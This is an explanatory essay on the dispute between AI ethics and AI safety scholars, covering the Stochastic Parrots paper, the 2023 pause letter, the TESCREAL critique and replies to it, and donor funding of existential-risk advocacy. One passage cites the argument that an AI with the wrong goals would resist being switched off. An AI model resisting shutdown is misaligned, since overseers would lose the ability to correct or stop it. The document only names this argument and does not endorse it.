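# How AI Ethics Scholars Frame Existential-Risk Concern as a Billionaire Ideology

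## AI ethics, AI safety and the 2023 pause letter

AI ethics and AI safety are two research communities that study the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) but disagree about which deserve the most attention. AI ethics researchers work mainly on the present harms of AI systems, such as discrimination, surveillance, labour exploitation and pollution, and on the power of those who build and deploy the systems. AI safety researchers work mainly on preventing severe accidents, misuse and loss of control of advanced AI. Many of them believe that AI poses an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. They usually have in mind artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that would match or exceed people at most mental tasks, though definitions vary.

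Effective altruism (EA) and longtermism also come up often in the dispute. EA is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good, and its donors supply much of the money for AI safety. Longtermism, which many effective altruists hold, is the view that effects on the far future are among the most important considerations in ethics. Longtermists consider extinction especially grave because it would kill everyone alive at the time and prevent any later generations from existing.

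Some AI ethics scholars, especially the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres, argue that fear of extinction from AI is an ideology of wealthy technologists that draws attention away from present harms. Their argument contains four claims. The privilege claim is that people are free to worry about hypothetical catastrophes because AI's present harms fall on others. The descent claim is that the fear grew out of eugenics and transhumanism, the project of enhancing human beings through technology. The donor claim is that the fear became prominent because rich people paid to spread it. The company-interest claim is that talk of extinction helps AI companies, either by making their products look powerful or by shaping regulation in their favor.

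A reader could accept any one of these claims and reject the rest. None of them by itself settles whether the risk is real. A belief can have ugly origins and self-interested backers and still be true, and whether AI could cause a catastrophe depends on what AI systems can do and how well people can control them. The claims still matter because most people have to judge the risk by listening to experts. If money or social position decides which experts get a hearing, a long list of worried experts is weaker evidence than it seems.

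### "Stochastic Parrots"

Gebru's side of the dispute goes back to a paper on language models, the systems that learn to predict text and underlie chatbots such as ChatGPT. She wrote it while at Google with Emily M. Bender, a linguistics professor at the University of Washington; Angelina McMillan-Major, also of Washington; and Margaret Mitchell, who oversaw ethical AI research at Google and is listed as "Shmargaret Shmitchell". Gebru says Google fired both her and Mitchell because of the paper. Simonite (2021), in *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru*, described a company that hired a critic of biased AI and then forced her out. Gebru later founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which she directs.

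Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, asked whether language models had grown too big. They began with environmental harm, citing a published estimate that a single training procedure emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, against about 5 tonnes a year for the average person. The people harmed are seldom the ones who benefit. The Maldives may be under water by 2100, for example, yet developers were not building large models for Dhivehi, the language spoken there. Text from the web also overrepresents dominant viewpoints, so a model trained on it picks up prejudices about sex, race and disability. Developers who gather more text than they can document lose track of what their model has learned from.

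The title of "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" refers to its argument that a language model learns only from the form of text, with no access to its meaning. The paper describes a model as "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to their probability, "without any reference to meaning". People tend to hear an intention behind fluent language, so they supply the meaning themselves and may trust words for which nobody is accountable. One of the paper's examples is a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested after translation software turned his Facebook post, "good morning" in Arabic, into "attack them" in Hebrew. The paper recommends that researchers weigh environmental impact and financial cost before they start, assemble smaller and better documented datasets, consider in advance how a project might fail, and look for research directions other than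 ever larger models.

The points about cost, data and bias hold whether or not a model understands anything. Later progress is more likely to weaken the argument about meaning, which concerned GPT-3 and its contemporaries. The authors relied heavily on that argument in their response to the pause letter.

### Gebru's essay on effective altruism

The paper was not about machines becoming too powerful. Gebru took up that subject in *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'*, an essay Wired published on 30 November 2022, shortly after FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange of the EA donor Sam Bankman-Fried, went bankrupt. Effective altruists, whom she described as overwhelmingly white and male, had concluded that the world's most pressing problem was stopping an AGI from exterminating humanity. They also thought AGI was probably inevitable, so they set out to make it benevolent,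 and billionaires funded the attempt.

Gebru's main example was OpenAI. In 2015 Elon Musk, Peter Thiel and others committed $1 billion to the laboratory, which was meant to develop AGI for the benefit of all. Five years later OpenAI released GPT-3, which by her account set off a race to build larger models with the faults she and her colleagues had warned about. Anthropic, which former OpenAI executives founded as a safety company, had raised $704 million, most of which she said came from EA billionaires. An AI safety workshop was offering $100,000 in best-paper prizes, a sum she had not seen in any academic discipline. "Research priorities follow the funding," she wrote. As an alternative she pointed to Te Hiku Media, which built language technology to revive te reo Māori under a licence that puts Māori interests first.

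In the essay, Gebru makes both the privilege and donor claims plainly, and writes of an apocalypse "imagined by the privileged few". She also makes a version of the company-interest claim, arguing that fear of a bad AGI gave people a reason to found companies that would build a good one. The essay does not include the descent claim, which Gebru and Torres made later under the acronym TESCREAL, which groups effective altruism and longtermism with five other movements.

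The evidence about OpenAI is the strongest part of the argument, since its founders gave safe and beneficial AGI as their reason for building it. It applies less easily to AI safety research in general, because a researcher and a company may share a donor and still want different things. One commenter on an effective altruism forum, where a reader had reposted the essay, similarly objected that Gebru had wrongly inferred that investors' interests had captured the research they paid for. The commenter thought effective altruists could best disprove her by working on the harms she raised. Another saw no point in answering what they considered bad-faith attacks.

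### The letter of March 2023

Four months later the quarrel reached a much larger public through an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks from technology. *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023, called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It asked that the pause be public and verifiable and include every key actor, and that governments impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. During the pause, labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, which outsiders would audit. Other AI research could continue.

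More than 1,100 people had signed when Fortune (2023) reported on the letter a week later. They included Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the heads of two AI companies, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture. Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, also signed. The Institute later counted 31,810 signatures. PC Gamer noted in *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* that a few of the early names were false, including that of the Chinese president, Xi Jinping.

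The letter gave present harms a small place. The Institute asked whether people should let machines fill their information channels with "propaganda and untruth", and whether they should automate away all the jobs. It then asked about nonhuman minds that might replace humanity and about "loss of control of our civilization". It added that such decisions should not fall to "unelected tech leaders". The policies it listed included watermarks for synthetic media, auditing, liability for harm that AI causes, and institutions to cope with economic and political disruption. The letter does not mention discrimination, surveillance, pollution or the people who label training data.

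The Institute cited a dozen works, starting with "Stochastic Parrots", to support its opening assertion that AI systems "with human-competitive intelligence" can pose profound risks.

### The answer from the paper's authors

Gebru, Bender and their two co-authors (2023) replied on 31 March in a statement on DAIR's website. They agreed with several of the Institute's recommendations and pointed out that they had proposed measures such as watermarking two years earlier. They said these measures were overshadowed by "fearmongering and AI hype", a phrase Fox Business quoted in *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*.

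The four authors objected to the hype partly because they considered the Institute's "powerful digital minds" imaginary. Bender made the point separately on Twitter, as Popular Science reported in *There's a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter*. She agreed that the labs were in an out-of-control race, but said that nobody had built a digital mind or was building one. The four also thought such language was harmful because it leads people to imagine a sentient being behind the text, and so to trust ChatGPT's output uncritically, and because it shifts blame for bad results from a company to a machine. Axbom (2023), recommending the statement to others, quoted its sentence "Accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders."

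The four authors were not surprised that such a letter came from a longtermist organisation. They associated the Institute with a future of enhanced "posthumans" who colonise space and create trillions of digital people, and they called longtermism a dangerous ideology that ignores the actual harms of AI. The claim that longtermism descends from eugenics begins to appear in a footnote about the Institute's wording. The Institute had listed eugenics, beside human cloning, among technologies that had "potentially catastrophic" effects and that society had halted. The four objected that eugenics had done real harm and continues today. Their complaint about the wording is fair, but it is weak evidence of descent because the Institute was citing eugenics as something worth stopping.

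The authors wrote that "it is dangerous to distract ourselves" with either an AI utopia or an AI apocalypse. This is the distraction argument, the claim that attention to existential risk takes attention, money or law away from present harms. They said the Institute had entirely left out three ongoing harms: the exploitation of workers and theft of data, the spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They were right about workers and data but overstated the case on synthetic media and concentrated power. The Institute had asked about propaganda and mentioned unelected tech leaders, although it treated both problems as future dangers rather than present harms.

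DAIR's summary of the *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* listed transparency, accountability and an end to exploitative labour practices as remedies. According to the passages quoted in Coldewey's (2023) *Ethicists fire back at 'AI Pause' letter*, the statement argued that companies should have to disclose their training data and model architectures, that people should always know when they are looking at synthetic media, and that those who build a system should be accountable for what it produces. It called for a say in these decisions for the people AI affects most, such as migrants who face "digital border walls", workers traumatised by filtering disturbing output, and artists whose work companies take. It also denied that anyone has a duty to adjust to the priorities of "a few privileged individuals".

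Mitchell, by then chief ethical scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, made the privilege claim most sharply in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, where she said that ignoring active harms "is a privilege that some of us don't have". As a complaint about priorities, her remark doesn't depend on how likely extinction is, since someone the police arrest because of a faulty face match has a problem today. Explaining why other people fear extinction would require evidence about who holds the fear, and Mitchell offered none. In another open letter, hosted by the media advocacy group Free Press and signed by Gebru among others, digital-rights advocates argued that for refugees who lose the right to asylum "the present risks are existential". The word there means the ruin of particular lives rather than the end of humanity, so both sides could call their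 subject existential without contradicting each other.

### Replies and the evidence from the signatories

Max Tegmark, the physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, told Reuters that people should take both short-term and long-term risks seriously. He said that citing "Stochastic Parrots" meant only that the cited authors endorsed the one sentence in the letter that cited them. The citation was a mistake even by this standard, because the sentence presupposes AI with human-competitive intelligence, and Bender and her colleagues had argued in the paper that language models understand nothing.

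Two other researchers whose work the Institute had cited gave Reuters opposing views. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, stood by the letter and thought it sensible to consider events that look unlikely but would be devastating. Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut objected to the citation. Her research examined how the AI of the time could already affect decisions on existential threats such as climate change and nuclear war. She argued that AI "does not need to reach human-level intelligence" to make those threats worse. Her position links present AI to existential risk, so it is hard to place in a dispute divided between present harms and existential risk.

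The Institute gave a fuller answer in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023), published on the same day as the DAIR statement. It listed discrimination and bias, misinformation, concentrated economic power, effects on labour, weapons and environmental damage, and called these and the larger risks "not mutually exclusive". It also said that it had supported laws against these harms, including the European Union's AI Act. The FAQ does not refute the distraction argument, because compatible concerns can still compete for press coverage, but it does count against the idea that the Institute was indifferent to these harms. So does some of the Institute's later conduct. In October 2023 it joined the youth group Encode Justice in a letter on both present harms and emerging threats, and in May 2026, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center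 workers*, it signed a labour coalition's appeal on AI at work.

One signatory, Bengio, explained in *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test* that he feared the concentration of power and the manipulation of democratic politics. He wrote that he was "not aligned" with much longtermist writing and that damage to people alive today "should not be put aside".

He was probably not unusual. For *Why They're Worried*, a paper for a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Struckman and Kupiec (2023) wrote to 143 people, mostly from among the first signatories, received 37 contributions and spoke with 21 signatories at length. A large majority did not expect the apocalyptic scenario in parts of the letter, and almost none had much hope of a six-month pause. They talked about misinformation, lost jobs, fraud and the power of large companies. Moshe Vardi,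 a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line" but signed because he wanted a public statement that AI was too important to leave to the free market. The sample is small, about three-quarters of those approached did not contribute, and Struckman and Kupiec wrote to extra signatories from MIT to raise the response rate. Even so, the evidence does not fit well with a picture of the signatories as followers of a longtermist creed. It also lends some support to the critics' complaint about emphasis, since many signatories would have written a letter that said more about the present.

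### Who stood to gain from a pause

This episode gives mixed support to the claim that such warnings serve company interests. A pause on anything stronger than GPT-4 would have hurt the leading labs most, especially OpenAI, the market leader, and their heads largely did not sign. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, complained that the letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause", according to Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023).

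Spinellis, in *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI*, argued that the letter's limit fitted OpenAI's product so closely that it would simply give other companies time to catch up, and that many of the signatories were affiliated with such companies. This suspicion fits Musk best. Fox Business, in *Elon Musk launches new artificial intelligence company, X.AI*, described a Nevada filing that lists him as sole director of a new AI company. The filing is dated 9 March, thirteen days before the date on the letter. Dawn (2023) relayed a report that he had also bought thousands of processors for an AI project at Twitter, which he owned.

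Tegmark found the suspicion "quite hilarious" and told Reuters that Musk, whose foundation was a major donor to the Institute, had no role in the drafting. According to the Institute, its staff wrote the text in consultation with Bengio, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the heads of several non-profit groups, and the other signatories saw it only when asked to sign. Musk's motives are therefore weak evidence of why the Institute wrote the letter or why academics signed it. The labs did not pause, so nobody could observe which companies a pause would have helped. The Decoder judged in *The AI pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* that the letter had no effect on the industry's pace.

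## The TESCREAL argument and the replies to it

Eugenics had come up only in a footnote to the DAIR statement, but Gebru and Torres made it central to "The TESCREAL Bundle", published in April 2024 in *Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power*, a special issue of the online journal First Monday. Gebru had been using the acronym in public since early 2023. They asked why so many well-funded organisations were trying to build AGI, and concluded that the ambition grew out of ideologies descended from twentieth-century eugenics. According to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Jaiswal's (2025) summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Gebru and Torres drew on the writings of leading figures, journalism about the money and ties between organisations, and histories of eugenics and transhumanism.

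### A machine without a specification

The argument starts from the vagueness of AGI as a goal. Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, an online companion to the paper, collects several definitions. OpenAI's charter describes autonomous systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". Cassio Pennachin and Ben Goertzel, who edited the first book on AGI in 2007, had in mind a program with its own "thoughts, worries, feelings", though a machine could meet OpenAI's definition without having feelings. Peter Voss, who claims to have helped coin the term, defined it as a computer that matches the cognitive abilities of a smart, well-educated person.

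Engineers usually test a product against the job it has to do. For example, they know how much weight a lift must carry and can load it with more. Nobody can draw up such a test for a machine meant to do any task in any circumstances, so Gebru and Torres conclude that nobody can build it to be safe. One of their examples is Galactica, a language model that Meta advertised as able to summarise academic papers, solve maths problems and more. Meta withdrew the public demonstration after three days. By then, users had made the model produce authoritative-sounding nonsense on subjects from crushed glass to antisemitism.

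This is a good argument against promises of an AGI that is safe for every use, but a weaker one against partial tests. A developer can check whether a general-purpose system will explain how to make a weapon, or whether it stops when told to, without listing everything else people might do with it.

### From eugenics to AGI

Gebru and Torres think the goal makes poor sense as engineering, so they look for its appeal in the history of ideas. They begin with Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics" in 1883 for improving the human stock. Eugenicists wanted people they considered fit to have more children and people they considered unfit to have fewer. California carried out forced sterilisations from 1909 to 1979, and Nazi Germany used California's programme as a template. Gebru and Torres call this the first wave. A second wave followed the development of genetic engineering, which raised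 the prospect of altering people within a single generation. Supporters of the second wave say they have left the old prejudices behind and would let individuals choose freely, but Gebru and Torres doubt this.

The biologist Julian Huxley connects eugenics to transhumanism. In 1957 he wrote that the human species could "transcend itself", and from 1959 to 1962 he was president of the British Eugenics Society. Torres described the reasoning at a public event with Gebru, of which Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?* is the transcript. If breeding or technology could produce the best possible human beings, there was no reason to stop there, and people might go on to create a superior "posthuman" species. An organised transhumanist movement emerged in the late 1980s and early 1990s, and the other movements in the acronym grew up around it:

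- Extropianism was the first organised form of transhumanism, a libertarian movement that hoped for limitless growth in intelligence and lifespan.
- Singularitarianism is the belief that self-improving AI will soon surpass humanity and bring a rupture in history called the Singularity.
- Cosmism, in its modern form, looks forward to humanity's successors spreading through space and re-engineering the universe.
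- Rationalism is a community, formed around the website LessWrong, that tries to improve human reasoning and takes a strong interest in AI.
- Effective altruism, in Torres's description, is what happens when rationalists turn from reasoning to morality.
- Longtermism, Torres added, is what follows when effective altruists consider how many people the universe could hold in future.

Torres gave a practical reason for putting all seven under one name, which was that Gebru and Torres kept having to list several of them for one person after another. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, for example, is a transhumanist who took part in the Extropian movement, expects a Singularity, knows the leading Cosmist, Goertzel, and helped to found longtermism. His institute at Oxford shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism. Torres also thinks the ideas belong together, with transhumanism as the "backbone"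 and longtermism combining the main themes into a single account of what the future should be.

The overlap among people is easy to document, but a shared doctrine is harder to identify. Gebru remarked at the event that the rationalist, effective altruist and longtermist part of the bundle "does not have to be transhumanist", and suggested that all seven share a utilitarian habit of maximising some quantity. Torres agreed that utilitarianism had been hugely influential, but added that a transhumanist, an effective altruist or even a longtermist need not be a utilitarian. By their own account, then, the bundle is a historical association, and knowing that someone holds one of the seven beliefs is not enough to infer that they hold another.

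Gebru and Torres also argue that the prejudices of the first wave survive in these communities. Their evidence includes messages from 1996 in which leading Extropians ranked races by intelligence, and approving citations of Charles Murray, whom Gebru and Torres call a scientific racist. They also quote Carla Cremer, a former effective altruist, on an internal scoring scheme that subtracted points for an IQ of 100 and added points only for an IQ above 120. These examples are damaging regardless of what Huxley believed, but they don't show how common such attitudes are, which would take a survey of the members.

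The most direct link to AGI is Goertzel, who hoped to build what he called "transhuman AGI". Shane Legg suggested the term AGI for the 2007 book and in 2010 co-founded the AI company DeepMind, whose founders approached the investor Peter Thiel after the Singularity Summit conference. Gebru said of her findings, "It's a direct link to eugenics." The TESCREAL ideologies are a plausible motive for the early companies, since AGI was then a fringe interest with no obvious profit in it.

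The race to build AGI may have other explanations. The 1955 proposal that launched AI as a field already had the goal of building machines capable of the most advanced human thought, decades before the Extropy Institute was founded. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, and Microsoft reportedly invested $10 billion in OpenAI the following year. A company with no interest in posthumans could then have joined the race simply to make money. Gebru and Torres acknowledge that many people working on AGI don't hold these views, and claim only that the ideologies drive the race. To show how much the ideologies drive it today, they would have to separate the effect of ideology from that of commercial competition.

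### Utopia, apocalypse and the language of safety

The last part of Gebru and Torres's argument concerns two stories that AGI's supporters tell, that a machine sharing human values will end disease and death and that one that does not share them will kill everyone. Bostrom called doom the "default outcome". Gebru and Torres describe the stories as two sides of the same coin, because the same people often tell both and conclude that somebody trustworthy must build AGI first. Gebru offered Musk as the clearest case. Musk warned of catastrophe after Google bought DeepMind, then helped to found OpenAI. After Microsoft invested in OpenAI, he signed the pause letter and started his own company.

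Gebru and Torres think that talk of safety protects companies building AGI, because it lets them present themselves as guardians of humanity while "creating unsafe products, centralizing power, and evading accountability". They also list harms that they attribute to the race to build AGI. Kenyan workers earned as little as $1.32 an hour labelling descriptions of sexual abuse and violence for OpenAI's filters. LAION-5B, a collection of five billion images used to train image generators, went offline in December 2023 after child sexual abuse material was found in it. Lesan AI, a start-up that translates Ethiopian languages, lost investors who believed that OpenAI and Meta had made it obsolete, although large models did poorly in those languages.

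Their remedy is to build "well-defined, well-scoped systems" for particular tasks. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), a position paper whose authors include Margaret Mitchell, a co-author of "Stochastic Parrots", similarly recommends specific engineering and social goals. It argues that a fixation on AGI makes it harder for researchers to work out which goals are worth pursuing. Neither this argument nor the one about testing depends on a premise about eugenics, so a reader who rejects the lineage can still accept the remedy.

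### A former longtermist

Torres writes about these movements as a former member. In an interview with Sirius, *TESCREALism. Has The Silicon Valley Ruling Class Gone To Crazy Town?*, Torres recalled encountering transhumanism in the mid-2000s and at first being very critical of it. Torres then worked on existential risk among longtermists for years, starting before the word "longtermism" was coined in 2017.

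At the Truthdig event Torres gave three reasons for leaving. Reading scholars who were not white men had made the techno-utopian vision seem impoverished. After studying population ethics, the part of philosophy about how many people should exist and how well off they should be, Torres found the case for longtermism too weak to justify its influence. Torres also thought longtermism combined a vision of utopia with the view that ends justify means, as some violent movements had in the past.

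The last reason concerns what people might do, and it accounts for much of the alarm in Torres's writing. In Truthdig's *‘Before It’s Too Late, Buddy’*, Torres wrote that in 2021 nobody in the bundle was calling for preemptive violence or mass surveillance. The worry was that true believers could use the ideas to justify such measures.

### Shared premises or a single creed

In *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, a 2024 essay for the magazine Asterisk, Ozy Brennan accepts part of the analysis, agreeing that people in Silicon Valley share assumptions that outsiders find strange and insiders no longer notice. Brennan compares them with Republicans and Democrats, who seem to agree on little. A medieval peasant learning about American politics, however, would notice that both parties believe in elections and free speech, and would need a name for what they have in common. Brennan finds TESCREAL useful as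 that kind of name for Silicon Valley's shared assumptions.

Brennan objects that Torres treats the shared premises of a debate as a single creed. An effective altruist may worry about advanced AI and reject transhumanism. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), a paper on the assumptions behind talk of AGI, similarly warns that sceptics including Gebru and Torres risk making their target look more uniform than it is.

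Torres replied in a "TESCREAL FAQ" that not everyone who identifies with a letter of the acronym is a TESCREAList. Effective altruists who care only about global poverty or animal welfare, and not about AGI or longtermism, "would not count". This does not settle Brennan's harder case of the person who fears AI but rejects the posthuman future, which matters most for a theory about where the fear comes from.

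Brennan also thinks the real disagreement is about facts. People who expect AI to threaten extinction within 30 years will worry about AI, and people who don't will worry more about climate change. "The philosophy doesn't really enter into it," Brennan writes. That is true if the risk is large, because eight billion living people are reason enough to act, but the philosophy matters more if the risk is small. Cutting the chance of extinction by one in a million would save 8,000 living people, on average. Bostrom has estimated that the accessible universe could hold 10<sup>58</sup> future digital people. If they count equally, the same cut is worth 10<sup>52</sup> lives and outweighs almost anything else a person could do.

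Brennan answers that hardly anyone reasons this way in practice, and that most people who have reorganised their lives around AI expect it well before 2100. But Gebru remembered someone returning from an effective altruism conference more than a decade earlier with this argument about tiny chances. The philosophy also has serious defenders, even if the typical worried researcher does not rely on it. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill wrote in 2019 that in evaluating actions "we may simply ignore" effects in the first 100 or even 1,000 years.

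Brennan ends the essay by attacking Torres's proposals, which have included slowing or halting technological innovation. Brennan points out that for most of history only about half of all children lived to 15, and 96 per cent do now. This is a fair challenge to Torres's politics, but it is irrelevant to whether the seven movements belong together.

James Hughes, who directs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, and Eli Sennesh, a postdoctoral researcher at Vanderbilt University, wrote a harsher reply from the left, "Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL". They share some of the criticisms of these philosophies and of the technology elite. But they think Gebru and Torres have imagined a cabal, linking people and institutions in a reactionary plot even though the ideas also have progressive followers. They fear that wholesale condemnation will discourage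 the left from thinking about emerging technology at all. Both were still making this case in November 2025 on *Are we living in fast times*, an episode of the podcast Bungacast about technology and progress.

Most of the argument is wrongly called a conspiracy theory. A conspiracy needs secrecy, and Gebru and Torres rely on published books, public grants and people who openly belonged to several of the groups. The objection that the movements have progressive followers is stronger. If transhumanism has a socialist wing and a libertarian wing, we cannot infer a given transhumanist's views on race, disability or the distribution of wealth from the movement's ancestry alone.

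### Yudkowsky and Andreessen

Gebru and Torres place both Eliezer Yudkowsky and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen in the bundle, though the two want opposite things. Yudkowsky, who founded the rationalist community, believes that nobody knows how to build an AGI that would not wipe out humanity. He wants research paused indefinitely and supports a treaty that would permit military strikes to enforce the pause. Andreessen expects AI to be the most beneficial invention in history and holds people who delay it responsible for the deaths it could have prevented. His Twitter profile included the word "TESCREAList" for a while, as Torres (2023) noted in *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*.

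The TESCREAL label helps explain why the two sides are having this argument at all. According to Brennan, both assume that human minds are not unique, that the future will soon become very strange, that AI will do much to determine its course, and that intelligences descended from humanity should spread among the stars. Someone who found all this absurd would have little reason to join either side. The label also fits Yudkowsky's early career. He was active among the Extropians and in 2000 founded the Singularity Institute, later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, when he was more hopeful about the Singularity.

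The TESCREAL label cannot explain why "doomers" and "accelerationists" disagree. At the Truthdig event, Torres said that the two groups share a vision of utopia and differ mainly in how likely they think AGI is to kill everyone. Brennan would put it in much the same way. In the early 2000s, Yudkowsky went from hope to alarm because he changed his mind about whether people could control AGI. He stayed in the movement, so his membership cannot account for the change.

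The TESCREAL label also doesn't predict what policy someone will support. According to Brennan, Torres favours a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one. Torres is much closer to Yudkowsky on that question than Yudkowsky is to Andreessen. The argument about testing even supports Yudkowsky's position, because he fears a machine that nobody can show to be safe.

### What a belief's history can show

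The history of a belief counts against it when the same causes would have produced it whether or not it was true, and the believer has no other grounds for it. Suppose a man believes that a restaurant is dirty only because someone told him so, and he then learns that this person owns a rival restaurant. He should drop the belief, since the rival would have said the same about a clean kitchen, though he hasn't learned that the kitchen is clean. If he has seen rats there himself, what the rival said doesn't matter.

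The number of experts who worry about AI is weaker evidence of risk if most of them got their concern from one close-knit community, because their opinions are then not independent. But anyone can examine the argument that an AI with the wrong goals would resist being switched off. That argument came from a former Extropian, which doesn't affect whether it is sound.

Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of modern AI, are harder cases for Gebru and Torres's argument. Gebru said that neither man had been part of the TESCREAL bundle. She traced Bengio's alarm to conversations with Max Tegmark, and Hinton's position to his former student Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. Torres recalled that longtermists had struggled for years to persuade people like them. The two men may have finally picked up the ideology from friends, or they may have changed their minds because AI had improved.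 Deciding between these explanations would require looking at the reasons they give, not just whom they talked to.

Eugenics is also more relevant to the hopes in the TESCREAL bundle than to the fears. It may help explain why someone would want a superior successor to humanity, but a person who finds that prospect repellent has just as much reason to fear being killed by such a successor, and arguably more reason to oppose building it.

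Gebru and Torres's argument also has an ancestry. *Exploring the anti TESCREAL ideology*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, traces their language about millenarianism to twentieth-century Christian theology. If having a disreputable or unnoticed ancestor were enough to refute a view, this would count against theirs too.

Most of Gebru and Torres's paper does not need such an inference. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, DAIR's page about the paper, describes its subject as the framework that "motivates much of this goal", which is a claim about motives. Their case for systems with defined tasks rests on testing and on harm to workers and users. They need a further argument when they ask people to disregard the danger, as Gebru did when she told the Truthdig audience not to "buy into this super intelligence hype". That advice is sound only if superintelligence is unlikely, distant or easy to control,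 and the history of eugenics provides no evidence about that.

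## Wealthy donors and the claim that extinction warnings crowd out present harms

In her Wired essay, Gebru argued that these fears spread because billionaires paid to promote them, a simpler explanation than eugenics. Payments are easier to trace than ideas because American charities have to disclose much of their finances. It is harder to determine whether the money also came at the expense of people whom AI already harms.

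### The donors

Musk was an early donor to the Future of Life Institute, which wrote the pause letter. Soon after the Institute's founding in 2014, he paid for what it calls the world's first academic grant programme in AI safety. The Musk Foundation gave the Institute $4 million in 2021, according to a tax filing reported in *Elon Musk gave $5.7 billion to charity last year* (Alexander, 2022). That was about 2.5% of the roughly $160 million the foundation gave away that year, which included $55 million to a children's hospital.

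The Institute received a far larger gift in 2021, in cryptocurrency, from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum. InfluenceWatch's profile *Future of Life Institute (FLI)* values the gift at $665.8 million. According to BingX's *Vitalik Buterin clarifies split with Future of Life Institute*, the Institute sold the tokens for about $500 million, and Buterin had expected $25 million at most.

The Future of Life Institute has been funded mainly by that gift ever since. In 2024 it took in $85,000 from individual and new donors and spent $17 million, according to an earlier version of its *Finances*. In 2025 it spent $46.2 million, including $26.7 million in grants to other charities and $5.8 million on media and outreach. It accepts no money from AI companies.

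Buterin has no part in the Institute's decisions, and he has said that he is no longer closely aligned with it because it moved from a broad agenda on existential risks to cultural and political advocacy about AI. This doesn't fit the picture of a billionaire buying a message, but it does show how much freedom one gift can give an organisation, since the Institute's five directors could change course without persuading its largest donor. One of the five is Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, who has also given the Institute money, though it lists no amount. The Institute used to name Tallinn as the one exception to its rule that donors do not influence its positions. It now adds that he is subject to the same conflict-of-interest policy as the other directors.

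The other major source is Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker funded by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and now called Coefficient Giving. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a 2025 position paper by Müller and Spielkamp for the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, puts Open Philanthropy's grants for AI safety research at $336 million, a figure from 2023. In 2026 the New York Post reported a much larger total from the Bull Moose Project, an advocacy group that counted $5.9 billion in spending by a network of donors around Coefficient Giving. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* calls the Post's account deceptive. Coefficient Giving also funds work on global health and animal welfare, so a total for its network is a poor measure of spending on AI.

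### Influence in Washington

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Fortune (2023), summarising the story, called the influence covert. The same month Matsakis (2023), in *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*, described several well-funded new groups, most of them linked to effective altruism. Some of the groups wanted limits on developing advanced models.

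Müller and Spielkamp cite the example of Max Katz, whom an Open Philanthropy fellowship placed with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. They call the placement a direct channel of influence. It certainly provided access, but they do not name a decision that Heinrich made differently because of Katz.

Money may matter more through the community it sustains than through any one adviser. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied that community in 2023. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) summarises their account of an "epistemic community", a group of researchers who share a focus on catastrophic risk, a set of methods and overlapping sources of funding. It grew up mainly outside universities and has its own vocabulary and canon. A donor doesn't need to tell its members what to think, because paying people who already hold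 a view increases the number who can work on it full time, write reports and answer a senator's questions.

Wealthy donors' funding is good evidence about why lawmakers heard so much about extinction and who chose the agenda, but it isn't evidence that the warnings are wrong. Similarly, the Ford Foundation has given at least $2 million to DAIR, Gebru's institute, and that funding is no reason to doubt that face recognition makes mistakes.

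### What the distraction argument has to show

In June 2023 the journal *Nature* published an editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". In a reply, *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk asks why people should not care about both kinds of risk.

The usual argument that extinction warnings crowd out present harms is that time and money are limited. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) write that spending on one possible future "inevitably implies a redirecting of resources" from another future or a present problem. That is true of resources as a whole, but it doesn't show which cause loses funding. If Moskovitz had never worried about AI, his money might have gone to malaria prevention rather than to audits of hiring software.

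Müller and Spielkamp accept that work on present accountability and work on long-term safety could in theory inform each other. But they think longtermist calculations about future people would keep the two in conflict even with unlimited goodwill, because "one framework is designed to override the other". The objection holds against anyone who sets priorities by those calculations alone, though Brennan doubts that many people do.

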